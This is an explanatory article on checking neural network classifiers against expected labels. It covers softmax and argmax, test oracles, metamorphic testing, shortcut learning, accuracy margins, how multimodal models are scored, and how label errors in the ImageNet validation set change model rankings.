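# Matching predictions to labels as the test of correctness for neural network classifiers, and its limits

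## What it means to check a classifier against a label

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a product review, to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it on examples and then test it on inputs kept out of training. Somebody has recorded the right class for each test input in advance, and this is called the expected label, target label or ground truth. The developers count the classifier as correct on an input when its top-ranked class matches the expected label. Its reported accuracy is normally the share of test inputs on which the two match.

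A computer can easily compare predictions to labels for thousands of inputs without anyone looking inside the network. But the test depends on the label being right and on a matching prediction having come from evidence related to the class.

### From an input to a class

A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. These numbers pass through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values in the preceding layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. In the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces any negative sum with zero. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which the input (0, 1) produces sums of 1, −2 and 1 at three hidden nodes. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 1, and the next layer repeats the procedure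 on those values. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the training examples.

The last layer has one node per class, and the value at each node is the score for its class. Suppose a network sorts photographs of farm animals into three classes, and a photograph of a cow in a pasture produces these made-up scores: cow 3.1, horse 1.9, sheep 0.4. Raw scores are awkward to read, because they can be negative and they do not add up to anything in particular. Most classifiers therefore apply softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive numbers with a sum of 1:

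softmax value of a class = e^(score of that class) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

| Class | Score | e^(score) | Softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 3.1 | 22.20 | 0.73 |
| Horse | 1.9 | 6.69 | 0.22 |
| Sheep | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.05 |

The final step is argmax, which returns the position of the largest value in a list. Here it returns cow. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, because a higher score has a higher exponential and every class shares the same divisor. Argmax therefore gives the same answer on the raw scores. Sun and colleagues skip softmax and define the network's label as the output node with the largest value. The softmax formula does not guarantee that 73 per cent of predictions with a value of 0.73 are right, although people often read the 0.73 as the network's confidence in "cow".

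Nothing in this arithmetic describes what a cow looks like. A programmer can check whether a payroll program applies a tax rule by looking for the line of code that applies it, but a classifier has only weights and no such line. The networks can also be large, and Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on networks with up to millions of neurons. A tester therefore mostly has to judge the classifier by its outputs, which requires some way to tell a good output from a bad one.

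### Test oracles and the oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether an output passes or fails. The computer scientist William Howden (2008) defined it as a means of determining whether a program's output or behaviour is correct, and traced the term to his own work of 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) also dates the term to 1978, and defines an oracle more formally as a function from a record of a test (the input and the output) to true or false. The function may be partial, giving no answer for some records.

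Many programs have no usable oracle, which is known as the oracle problem. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, which people write because they do not know the answer. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network of roads or cables. A tester can easily confirm that every step of the returned path exists, but for a large network, confirming that no shorter path exists is about as hard as the original task. One remedy is to write a second program for the same job and compare the outputs, but both programs may contain the same mistake and produce the same wrong answer.

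Nobody can write a specification of "cow" precise enough for a computer to derive the right answer from it, and a program that could supply the right answer for every photograph would make a photograph classifier unnecessary. Much of the testing literature offers little help with such classifiers because it starts from a specification. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012. They classed 317 as work on oracles that come from a formal specification and only 56 as work on what to do when no automatic oracle is available.

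In that last situation, the remaining source of answers is a person. A labelled test set is a human oracle consulted in advance. Somebody looks at each photograph once and records its class, and that record can then be used for every classifier tested on that photograph. Human judgement is expensive, and needing it only once per photograph largely explains why matching against labels became the default.

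The phrase "ground truth" can mislead here. Barr and colleagues use it for an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and they note that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. In machine learning it usually means the recorded label, which is only the answer some person or procedure gave. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristic devices, and labels can fairly be described the same way, as useful aids to a decision that sometimes point to the wrong one.

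### The label check and top-1 accuracy

Write f(x) for the list of scores that the classifier gives for input x, and y for the expected label. The label check is the test oracle with this rule:

pass(x, y) = 1 if argmax f(x) = y, and 0 otherwise

The cow photograph is labeled "cow" and argmax returns "cow", so the prediction passes. It would still pass if the scores were 3.1 for cow and 3.0 for horse, because only the highest-scoring class counts. If the horse score rose to 3.2, the prediction would become "horse" and fail.

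Top-1 accuracy is the average of the label check over a test set of n inputs:

top-1 accuracy = (pass(x₁, y₁) + pass(x₂, y₂) + … + pass(xₙ, yₙ)) ÷ n

A classifier whose prediction matches the label on 870 of 1,000 photographs has a top-1 accuracy of 0.87, or 87 per cent. The "1" refers to the single highest-ranked class. Easy and hard photographs count equally in the average, and the figure does not show which 130 photographs the classifier failed on.

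### Checking an output without knowing the right one

Checking a classifier against labels requires an expected label for every input. Chen and colleagues proposed a testing method that can work without expected labels, and several later methods for testing classifiers use the idea.

The usual example is a program that computes the sine of a number to 100 digits. Few testers know the correct digits of sin(1.234), but sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. The tester can therefore run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program is faulty, though the tester cannot tell which output is wrong. The equation is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a stated way.

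Such a relation doesn't have to be an equation between numbers. If every road on a map runs both ways, swapping the start and the destination must not change the shortest distance. A tester might require the farm-animal classifier to give a photograph and its mirror image the same class.

A program that violates a correct relation has a fault, but satisfying the relation proves much less. A program that returned zero for every input would satisfy the sine relation. Howden uses the term necessity oracle for a check that can show that an output is wrong but cannot, in general, show that it is right. His example is a program that merges two sorted files. The merged file must be as long as the two originals together, so a wrong length reveals an error, but a file of the right length may still hold the wrong records.

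Chen and colleagues were mainly concerned with tests that a program had already passed. Testers tended to set these aside as uninformative, but the three researchers argued that testers should assume the program still contains an error and build new tests from the old ones to expose it. Their example is a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to search. Because of an error, it skips one element too many when the search moves into the upper half. When it searches the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for 25, it correctly returns position 6, but it fails to find either of the neighbours, 18 and 40. Comparing the first output with the expected one would never have exposed the error, because a correct program returns the same position for that input.

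### Three outcomes for a single input

Something similar can happen with a classifier. Return to the photograph of the cow, and suppose the tester has decided that the prediction should depend on the animal itself, on its head, legs and outline, and not on the field behind it. The animal is then the relevant evidence. With a correct label, a test on this photograph can turn out in three ways:

- The network ranks horse or sheep first. The prediction is wrong.
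- The network ranks cow first, and the cow score depends on the animal. The prediction is correct and rests on relevant evidence.
- The network ranks cow first, but the cow score depends on the grass, perhaps because most cows in the training photographs stood on grass. The prediction is correct and rests on irrelevant evidence. Researchers call a decision rule of this sort a shortcut.

Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, draw the same division for text, using words instead of parts of an image. A prediction can be incorrect, correct because of words related in meaning to the class, or correct because of unrelated words. In their example of the third case, a classifier correctly labelled a negative Amazon review as negative, with high confidence. LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed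 to a prediction, gave high importance to "back", "the", "anything" and "through", none of which has much to do with a bad review. When the researchers deleted some of these words, the classifier labelled the review positive, although complaints such as "too slow" and "give up" were still there. When they inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a favourable review without changing its meaning, the prediction changed from positive to negative.

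A label check compares only the top-ranked class with the expected label, so a cow recognised by its outline and a cow recognised by its pasture both pass. Averaging over many photographs does not reveal the difference. Suppose two networks are correct on the same 870 of 1,000 photographs, but one relies on the animals throughout and the other relies on the backgrounds. Both have a top-1 accuracy of 0.87. A larger test set of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty around that number, but it would not distinguish the two networks as long as the backgrounds kept matching the labels.

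Separating the two cases requires further information. Nguyen Tung and colleagues add an explanation, which is a list of words with importance scores, and apply their oracle to the predicted class and the explanation together. They apply it only to correct predictions, because they consider the error itself more urgent to investigate when a prediction is incorrect. Their procedure therefore still checks the label before asking about evidence.

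How much this merging matters depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester only wants to know whether the network put a photograph in the right class, checking the prediction against a correct label is enough. If the tester also wants the prediction to rest on relevant evidence, the label check becomes a necessity oracle in Howden's sense. The tester can reject the prediction if it doesn't match the label, but a match doesn't show whether the network used relevant evidence.

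Even the narrower question has a clear answer only if the label is right. If an annotator had mistakenly labeled the photograph of the cow "horse", the check would mark a network wrong for ranking cow first and right for ranking horse first. Both results would be included in the accuracy figure as usual.

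## Running the label check and reading the score

Developers accept that a label may be wrong because they have no specification of a cow or a dog, and so have little besides labelled examples to test against. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) says "the oracle is the data" and warns that the data do not always represent the problem correctly.

### Why matching became the default

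Testing a classifier requires almost no extra labelling. *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* (Liem and Panichella, 2020) points out that a supervised learning project cannot start without labelled examples, because the network learns from inputs paired with the desired outputs. The developer therefore already has thousands of right answers and only needs to set some aside before training, whereas the developer of an ordinary program has to find a source of right answers when it is time to test.

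The check also works on any classifier, whatever its design. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, used the same photographs to score thirteen models, from networks trained on the photographs' classes to chatbots that accept images and answer in words. Laboratories working independently can compare results if they use the same test images and scoring method.

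ImageNet did much to make this normal. It is a database of millions of pictures from the internet, which crowd workers labelled with categories from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Researchers ran competitions on parts of it. In the 2012 competition, entrants wrote programs to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. The organisers supplied more than 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images for use during development, and 100,000 test images whose labels they released only at the end. Deep networks began to succeed at the task that year. According to Liem and Panichella, "results on ImageNet" in a research paper now usually means results on the 2012 task, and developers often publish a network's trained weights together with its accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. Anyone can download the weights and the images and repeat the check. In 2026, Kisel and colleagues still describe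 ImageNet as the de facto standard, even for chatbots.

### When held-out accuracy is enough

Suppose a farm has cameras in its fields. A developer picks 1,000 of their photographs at random and has them labelled correctly, and the network's predictions match 880 of the labels. If the cameras, animals and season stay the same, 88 per cent is a good estimate of how often the network will be right next month.

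The estimate holds no matter what the network depends on. If it recognises cows by the grass, and the cows go on standing on grass, the shortcut will go on giving the right answer as often as it did in the test. A farmer who only wants the animals counted loses nothing by it. Probability theory backs this up with a guarantee known as Hoeffding's inequality. Let p be the classifier's accuracy over the whole population of inputs and p̂ its accuracy on n independent random draws from that population. Then:

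probability that p̂ misses p by ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 50,000 draws, the probability that the measured error rate is off by a full percentage point is below 1 in 10,000. The formula has no term for the number of weights, the training method or the evidence behind the predictions. A critic who wants the tester to examine that evidence therefore has to argue either that future inputs will differ from the test set or that someone has a reason to care about the evidence beyond its effect on the error rate.

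Software reliability engineers define reliability as the probability of failure-free operation under specified conditions for a specified time. Guerriero (2020), in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, adapts this to classifiers by counting each misclassification as a failure, so that reliability is 1 − F/T, where T is the number of tests and F the number of failures. On a labelled set with one prediction per input, this equals top-1 accuracy.

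His experiment also gives an idea of how far off a reliability estimate can be without labels. He trained a small network on handwritten digits, treated 39,500 further images as unlabelled and ran 20,000 of them as tests, five times. Measured against the real labels, which he had kept back, the network's reliability was about 0.96. Replacing the labels with a majority vote among three networks gave about 0.986, and replacing them with a set of rules and learned failure patterns gave about 0.92. With 20,000 tests, chance alone would move the figure by only about 0.3 percentage points, so both estimates were off by roughly ten times that. Using the vote, the estimated error rate was about 1.4 per cent, when the real rate was about 4 per cent. This was one small network on an easy task, but the result helps explain why testers still pay people to label data.

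### Holding out data and fixing the input

A network with millions of weights can fit its training photographs very closely, so its score on them is a poor guide to how well it will classify new ones. Developers usually split the data into three parts. They train the network on the training set, choose between versions of it on the validation set, and measure the final score on the test set. If they choose the best of twenty versions and report its score on the same photographs they used to choose, part of its lead over the others is luck. Published ImageNet figures can have this problem because they normally come from the validation images.

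When data are scarce, developers often use k-fold cross-validation instead. They divide the examples into k parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. They usually report the average of the k scores.

The tester must also specify how each photograph is processed before it reaches the network. The four networks that Liem and Panichella examined accept only images of 224 by 224 pixels, so photographs have to be resized and cropped. The annotator who labelled one photograph "kneepad" had seen the whole picture, but cropping removed the kneepad and left a white patch. All four networks failed on the cropped image, and any network could have succeeded only by luck.

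### Turning output into a predicted label

Top-1 accuracy, the strictest common rule, counts a prediction as correct only if the highest-ranked class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy counts it as correct if the label is among the five highest-ranked classes. Researchers introduced top-5 accuracy for ImageNet because many images show more than one object but have only one label. A picture of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, with little to indicate which one the annotator labeled.

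Top-5 accuracy is so lenient that a system could score perfectly even if its first choice were almost always wrong. Liem and Panichella imagine a system that gives every picture a 99 per cent probability of being a triceratops, but always puts the expected label somewhere in the next four places. Neither top-1 nor top-5 accuracy distinguishes between small and large mistakes. Under top-1, calling a miniature poodle a standard poodle counts the same as calling it a beer bottle.

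Softmax values sum to 1, so a higher value for one class means less is left for the others. When the task is to name everything in a picture, developers therefore commonly use a sigmoid function, which gives each class its own value between 0 and 1. The classifier then predicts every class whose value reaches a threshold. Suppose a photograph shows a cow and a sheep, and the network outputs 0.91 for cow, 0.58 for sheep and 0.12 for horse. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly predicts cow and sheep. With a threshold of 0.6, it predicts only cow. The tester can count that prediction as wrong, because it doesn't match the full set of labels, or score it two out of three, because it is right that there is a cow and no horse. Since the threshold and the scoring rule can change the score while the network's output stays the same, the tester should set the threshold on validation data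 and choose the scoring rule before looking at the test results.

When a model gives one answer for a picture with several valid labels, Kisel and colleagues, who relabelled part of ImageNet, count the answer as correct if it matches any of those labels. They treat certain pairs of class names, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop", as interchangeable. Their annotators found no valid label for 1,345 of the 31,250 pictures, and they count every prediction on those pictures as correct, which contributes 4.3 percentage points to every model's score.

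### Models that answer in words

A chatbot that accepts images produces text and has no output node for a class such as "suspension bridge", so the tester has to convert the text into one of the classes before running the label check. Kisel and colleagues compared the usual ways of doing this on five such models.

In the closed-world task, the prompt lists all 1,000 class names and asks the model to choose one. The simplest scoring rule ignores capital letters and otherwise requires an exact match, so it counts any answer outside the list as wrong. InternVL3.5 gave such an answer for 0.9 per cent of the pictures, GPT-4o for 5.3 per cent, Qwen3-VL for 10.5 per cent and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8 per cent.

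To address this, the researchers use a text encoder, a model that turns a phrase into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. They encode the answer and all the class names, then pick the nearest name. The same method makes an open-world task possible, in which the prompt gives a few sample answers to show how specific the model should be, instead of a list of class names. Some answers have no good match under any rule. ImageNet has no class called "seagull", so a model that correctly answers "seagull" fails under exact matching, and nearest-name matching assigns its answer to whichever class name is closest.

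Four of the models could take the full list in their prompts. On 31,250 pictures with the original ImageNet labels, their accuracy was as follows:

| Model | List, exact match (%) | List, nearest name (%) | No list, nearest name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |

The choice of rule changes the ranking. LLaVA-OneVision trails InternVL3.5 by almost 21 points under exact matching but leads it by nearly 3 without a list. Earlier studies, which looked for the class name inside the answer, reported that models do worse without a list. Kisel and colleagues attribute that result to the matching method. In their own results, two models do better without a list and two do worse.

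Multiple-choice questions give the highest scores. GPT-4o chose the expected label for 99.6 per cent of a sample of 625 pictures when the other three options were randomly chosen wrong classes. It scored 90.7 per cent when the wrong options were classes that a strong image classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7 per cent when the list included all 999 other classes. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on a four-way question and 0.1 per cent on the full list, so these results should not be presented as if they measured the same thing.

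Small changes in format had large effects on some models' scores. When the models had to answer with a class's number instead of its name, LLaVA-OneVision's score fell from 42.6 to 7.7 per cent and Qwen3-VL's from 64.2 to 48.0, while GPT-4o's fell by only 4 points. Sending ten pictures per request instead of one cut LLaVA-OneVision's score to 27.2 per cent and left the other two almost unchanged. When all ten pictures came from the same class, however, GPT-4o's score rose from 75.8 to 86.0 per cent and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5 to 77.0. This grouping leaked information about the labels, which raised the scores because the models tended to repeat one answer for the whole batch.

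GPT-4o dates from 2024, and any of these choices may affect newer models differently. But when a model answers in words, its accuracy figure always depends on the prompt and the matching rule as well as the model, so a report that omits the prompt and the matching rule is hard to compare with others.

### The margin around an accuracy figure

Another 1,000 photographs from the same farm would give a slightly different score, and a confidence interval shows how large such differences are likely to be. Treat each photograph as a draw that passes with probability p. A single result, 1 or 0, has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For large n the average closely follows a bell curve, in which 95 per cent of the values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The tester doesn't know p and uses the measured accuracy p̂ in its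 place:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

For a classifier that scores 88 per cent on 1,000 photographs, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 1,000) = 0.020, or 2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 86 to 90 per cent. On 50,000 photographs the margin is 0.3 points and the interval is 87.7 to 88.3 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many photographs. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh photographs, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

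The formula is unreliable for scores near 100 per cent. A classifier that labels all 100 test examples correctly gets a margin of error of zero, even though a classifier with a true accuracy of 97 per cent would get the same score about once in twenty attempts. Other formulas, such as the Wilson interval, handle this case better.

Comparing two classifiers on the same photographs requires a different calculation. As Liem and Panichella note, two networks with the same accuracy may be right about different pictures. Suppose that on 1,000 photographs, only network A is right on 30, only network B is right on 10, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. A leads by 2 points. Only the 40 photographs on which they differ affect the lead, which has a margin of error of 1.2 points, so A is probably better. Using the networks' separate margins, about 2 points each, would make the lead look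 like noise.

A reported interval may also account for less uncertainty than a reader assumes. Kisel and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 74.7 per cent on the full list, with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.19 from repeated runs in which they changed the order of the choices. With 625 pictures, the formula above gives ±3.4. The narrower interval seems to reflect how much the score varies between runs on those pictures, which is reasonable to report, but it can't include the uncertainty from which 625 pictures were picked.

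All of this assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the inputs the classifier will receive in use. A thousand video frames of the same cow are not independent, and may hold little more information than a few photographs. ImageNet is also not a sample of what people ordinarily see. More than 100 of its 1,000 classes are kinds of dog, and Liem and Panichella remark that dogs hardly make up a tenth of what we see in real life. The 0.3-point margin on its 50,000 validation images describes uncertainty about performance on more images collected in the same way.

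A tester can sometimes correct for this kind of difference. Suppose a classifier is right about 95 per cent of cows and 80 per cent of sheep. Its accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each is 87.5 per cent. On a farm with nine sheep for every cow, its expected accuracy is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 80 = 81.5 per cent. The correction works only if the farm's cows and sheep look like those in the test set, and whether accuracy on one data set predicts accuracy on another has to be tested by experiment. It is more direct to test on inputs from actual use. These arrive without labels, and Guerriero, Lyu and Pietrantuono consider manual labelling still the most reliable way to get them. By the formula, labelling 1,000 randomly chosen inputs lets a tester estimate accuracy to within about 2 points, which is often good enough.

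### Mismatches and faulty code

Software engineers distinguish a failure, which is wrong behaviour that a user can see, from a fault, which is the defect in the code that causes it. If a payroll program prints the wrong tax, a programmer can find and repair the mistake in the code or the specification. A misclassification, however, can be a failure without a fault. A classifier with 88 per cent accuracy gets the other 12 per cent wrong even if its code is perfect, because training finds weights that fit the examples well but does not guarantee that they fit every new input.

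Some mismatches may not even be failures. Liem and Panichella ran four well-known networks, two from the VGG family and two from the ResNet family, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For 2,269 images, or 4.5 per cent, none of the four had the expected label in its top five. To sort these cases they used Shannon entropy, which measures how widely a network spreads its probabilities:

H = −(sum over all classes of probability × log₂ probability)

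The farm-animal classifier's values of 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05 give an entropy of about 1.0, out of a possible 1.58 for three classes. The entropy is 0 when one class has a value of 1. When all four networks missed the label with high entropy, the picture might contain no clear object, as with the kneepad that the crop removed. When they missed it with low entropy and agreed with each other, something else in the picture might be more prominent than the labelled object. For one photograph labelled "bucket", all four predicted "baseball" with a confidence of 1.0.

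Some errors seem to come from the list of classes rather than from a failure of vision. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and the four networks together confused laptop with notebook 114 times out of a possible 200 (50 images per class for each network).

Liem and Panichella conclude that a human can explain many of the mismatches and that these may not be true errors. They give examples but do not count how many of the 2,269 images this applies to, so 4.5 per cent is the share of images they searched, not a measured rate of bad labels. Agreement among the four networks is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts, because the networks all learned from the same training images and could have picked up the same shortcut. For safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars, Liem and Panichella say a system with 100 per cent top-1 accuracy on this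 data "should not exist at all", because it would have learned to treat ambiguous pictures as if they had one answer.

A high score does not show that the code is correct. In *An Approach to Software Testing of Machine Learning Applications*, Murphy, Kaiser and Arias (2007) tested programs that rank devices by how likely they are to fail. They wanted to check whether the code did what its specification required, not whether the algorithm learned well. One of the programs, SVM-Light, should in theory produce the same model whatever the order of the training examples. When they shuffled the examples, two of its three settings produced different models, which ranked the same devices differently. A researcher who knew the program explained that it works through the data in chunks and stops once the improvement becomes small enough. Scoring either ranking alone would not have revealed that the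 model depended on the order of the examples.

Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, measured how well faulty code can score. They used a tool to make faulty copies of two simple classifiers from Weka, a widely used machine learning package, inserting one small fault at random into each copy. They then ran tenfold cross-validation on simulated data with five classes. One classifier, k-nearest neighbours, labels an input by finding the training examples closest to it. The correct version had an error rate of 0.06 per cent on the data with the clearest differences between classes. In one faulty copy, a changed operator made the program overwrite the distance at each step instead of adding to it, so only the last of the five attributes counted. Its error rate was 1.55 per cent. Most developers would be pleased with 98.45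 per cent accuracy and would have no reason to suspect a bug from that score.

For the other classifier, naive Bayes, five faulty copies had exactly the same error rate as the original, 0.07 per cent. Metamorphic relations, such as the rule that reordering the attributes must not change the prediction, exposed all five, though some only on a tiny share of the inputs. A fault with so little effect might never matter to a user, but others would. On data with weaker differences between the classes, the faulty distance calculation raised the error rate from 3.95 to 10.58 per cent, but a developer would need to know the correct program's error rate to recognise that 10.58 was too high.

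These data sets were small, and neither classifier was a neural network. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) applies the same kind of test to a deep network for images. Faults may be even harder to notice in neural networks, because training adjusts the weights to whatever calculation the code performs and can partly compensate for a mistake in it.

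## Checking the labels in a test set

Liem and Panichella found examples of doubtful ImageNet labels but did not count them. Other researchers rechecked the images and found that roughly one ImageNet validation label in nine is wrong. Errors like these can make the worse of two classifiers look like the better one.

### How an expected label fails

Many of the errors come from how the ImageNet team collected labels. They searched the internet for pictures of a class, such as "pier", and asked crowd workers whether each picture showed one. A worker who considers only one class can easily accept a picture of something similar. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, give the example of a picture of a school bus labelled "passenger car". "School bus" is also an ImageNet class, and a worker who had seen both names would probably have chosen it.

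Some wrong class labels take an expert to notice. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The snake was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same to a non-expert.

In pictures of several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, the label is right, but other labels would be too. The label usually came from the search query and often didn't name the most prominent object. Other pictures show nothing on the list of 1,000 classes, so no answer is right, but matching predictions to labels still counts one answer as correct.

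Some classes also overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", which are synonyms, and for "agaric" and "mushroom", though every agaric is a mushroom. The class "tiger cat" contains pictures of striped tabbies, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. To fix these problems, the tester has to redefine classes or treat some of them as interchangeable, because looking harder at one picture does not help. The Visual Recognition Group's *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K*, a project page by the same Prague researchers, also lists duplicate images and differences between the training and validation pictures as problems.

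### Relabelling 50,000 images

Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set and released the result, ReImageNet, in August 2026. They trained seven annotators and divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related ones, so that nobody had to keep the full list in mind. Before labelling a group, the annotator looked through the pictures in each class, read about the subject, and wrote a working definition that fitted the pictures. For example, the class "ear, spike" nominally means a spike of grain, but most of its pictures showed corn.

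The annotator then drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. The original plan was to box every visible object, but then the number of labels depended on how hard each person looked. The software displayed 20 classes suggested by OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, and an annotator could also answer "not sure" or "none of ImageNet classes". The researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same pictures without telling them and compared the results. They revised the guidelines repeatedly as odd cases turned up. A second pass through the pictures was still under way when they published, and they expected it to bring only minor changes.

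The annotators found that 12.1 per cent of the original labels were wrong, that 33.3 per cent of the images had several valid labels, and that 3.8 per cent showed no ImageNet class. These groups overlap. The 6,036 wrong labels were on 2,763 images that showed one ImageNet class other than the labelled one, 1,387 that showed several classes but not the labelled one, and 1,886 that showed none. Of the 16,666 images with several valid labels, 15,279 have an original label that is correct but incomplete.

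Volkov and colleagues then rescored ten models, counting a prediction as correct if it matched any valid label for the image. Kisel and colleagues, from the same group, had used the same rule but had included images with no listed class, which Volkov and colleagues left out. They gave the multimodal models the open-world task and scored each answer by the nearest class name.

| Model | Type | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) | Change (points) |
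|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33 | 91.38 | +0.05 |
| EffNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.82 | 90.52 | +0.70 |
| EffNetV2 | Supervised | 87.07 | 88.23 | +1.16 |
| SigLIP2-g | Image-text | 86.74 | 88.99 | +2.25 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.49 | 87.69 | +1.20 |
| SigLIP2 | Image-text | 85.82 | 88.43 | +2.61 |
| SigLIP | Image-text | 84.87 | 87.86 | +2.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal | 72.54 | 77.64 | +5.10 |
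| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 70.95 | 77.04 | +6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal | 69.48 | 74.87 | +5.39 |

The supervised models, which rely on ImageNet's training labels, gained at most 1.2 points, while the multimodal models gained 5 to 6. EffNetV2 dropped from third place to fifth. The supervised models still lead, but their lead depends on the images. On images with a single listed class and a correct original label, EVA-02 beats GPT-5.4 by 96.9 to 80.9 per cent. Among single-class images with a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 names the class correctly 46.1 per cent of the time and EVA-02 35.6 per cent.

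### Why the error rates differ

Published error rates for the same 50,000 labels run from about 6 to about 20 per cent, largely because researchers count different things.

Guo (2026) uses ReImageNet in *Hard or Mislabeled?* and gets a label error rate of 11.1 per cent instead of 12. Guo excludes the 2 per cent of images that have an unsure annotation, which leaves 48,912, of which about 5,410 have a wrong label. Guo counts an original label as wrong if neither its class nor an interchangeable one is among the objects in the boxes, or if the picture shows no ImageNet class. A correct but incomplete label counts as correct.

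Guo counts 15.7 per cent of the labels as wrong under an older relabelling, ReaL ("reassessed labels"), which Beyer and colleagues published in 2020. They had six models propose classes for each image and kept the original label without human review when all six agreed with it. Five crowd workers looked at each of the remaining 24,889 images and answered yes, no or maybe for up to eight proposed classes at a time. A statistical method then gave more weight to workers with low estimated error rates. The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The procedure accepted no class for the other 3,163 images, and Guo counts each of these as a wrong label. They make up 6 per cent of the set, compared with 3.8 per cent in ReImageNet, and Guo names this as the main reason for the higher figure.

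The two relabellings also disagree about which labels are wrong. Of the 48,912 images, 3,008 have a wrong label under both, 2,402 only under ReImageNet and 4,448 only under ReaL. Guo reports this as 86 per cent agreement. That figure is high largely because most labels are right under either relabelling, and two relabellings that flagged these numbers of images at random would agree on 77 per cent.

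The lowest and highest figures both come from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They looked for errors in ten widely used test sets with a method called confident learning, which flags examples whose label fits badly with a model's predicted probabilities. For ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 images, and crowd workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8 per cent of the set. This was a minimum, since nobody had checked the other 89 per cent of images. Experts who later checked samples found problems with 41.4 per cent of the flagged images and 16.0 per cent of the unflagged ones, so the researchers estimated that the true rate was closer to 20 per cent. These problems include images where the original label and another class were both right. Without those images, the rates fall to 28.3 and 6.9 per cent, and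 the overall rate to about 9 per cent, much nearer to Guo's.

### When the worse model wins

Wrong labels in a test set can change the ranking of classifiers when one classifier matches them more often than another. If the wrong labels lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

Suppose 11 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong. Model A matches 90 per cent of the correct labels and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Model B matches 88 per cent of the correct labels and 40 per cent of the wrong ones:

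score of A = 0.89 × 90 + 0.11 × 10 = 81.2%

score of B = 0.89 × 88 + 0.11 × 40 = 82.7%

B scores 1.5 points higher than A only because it matches more of the wrong labels. It is less accurate than A on the correctly labelled images. With corrected labels, B could score at most 84.9 per cent, because it is certainly wrong on 40 per cent of the mislabelled images. A would overtake it with 85.6 per cent if it classified half of the mislabelled images correctly.

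If A leads by d on the correct labels and B leads by e on the wrong ones, B gets the higher overall score when the share of wrong labels exceeds d ÷ (d + e). Here that threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 30), or 6.25 per cent, so A would have scored higher with 5 per cent wrong labels.

The example depends on B matching 40 per cent of the wrong labels. If the errors were random, a classifier with 1,000 classes would hardly ever match them. But ImageNet's training and validation labels come from the same procedure, so a network can learn some of the errors that procedure tends to make. The figures from Volkov and colleagues imply that EVA-02 did. It matched the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images that show a listed class. Even if every acceptable answer it gave on the correctly labelled images was the original label, that would account for only 42,570 of the matches. It must therefore have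 matched at least 1,370 of the 4,150 wrong labels, or about a third, which is not far below the 40 per cent in the example.

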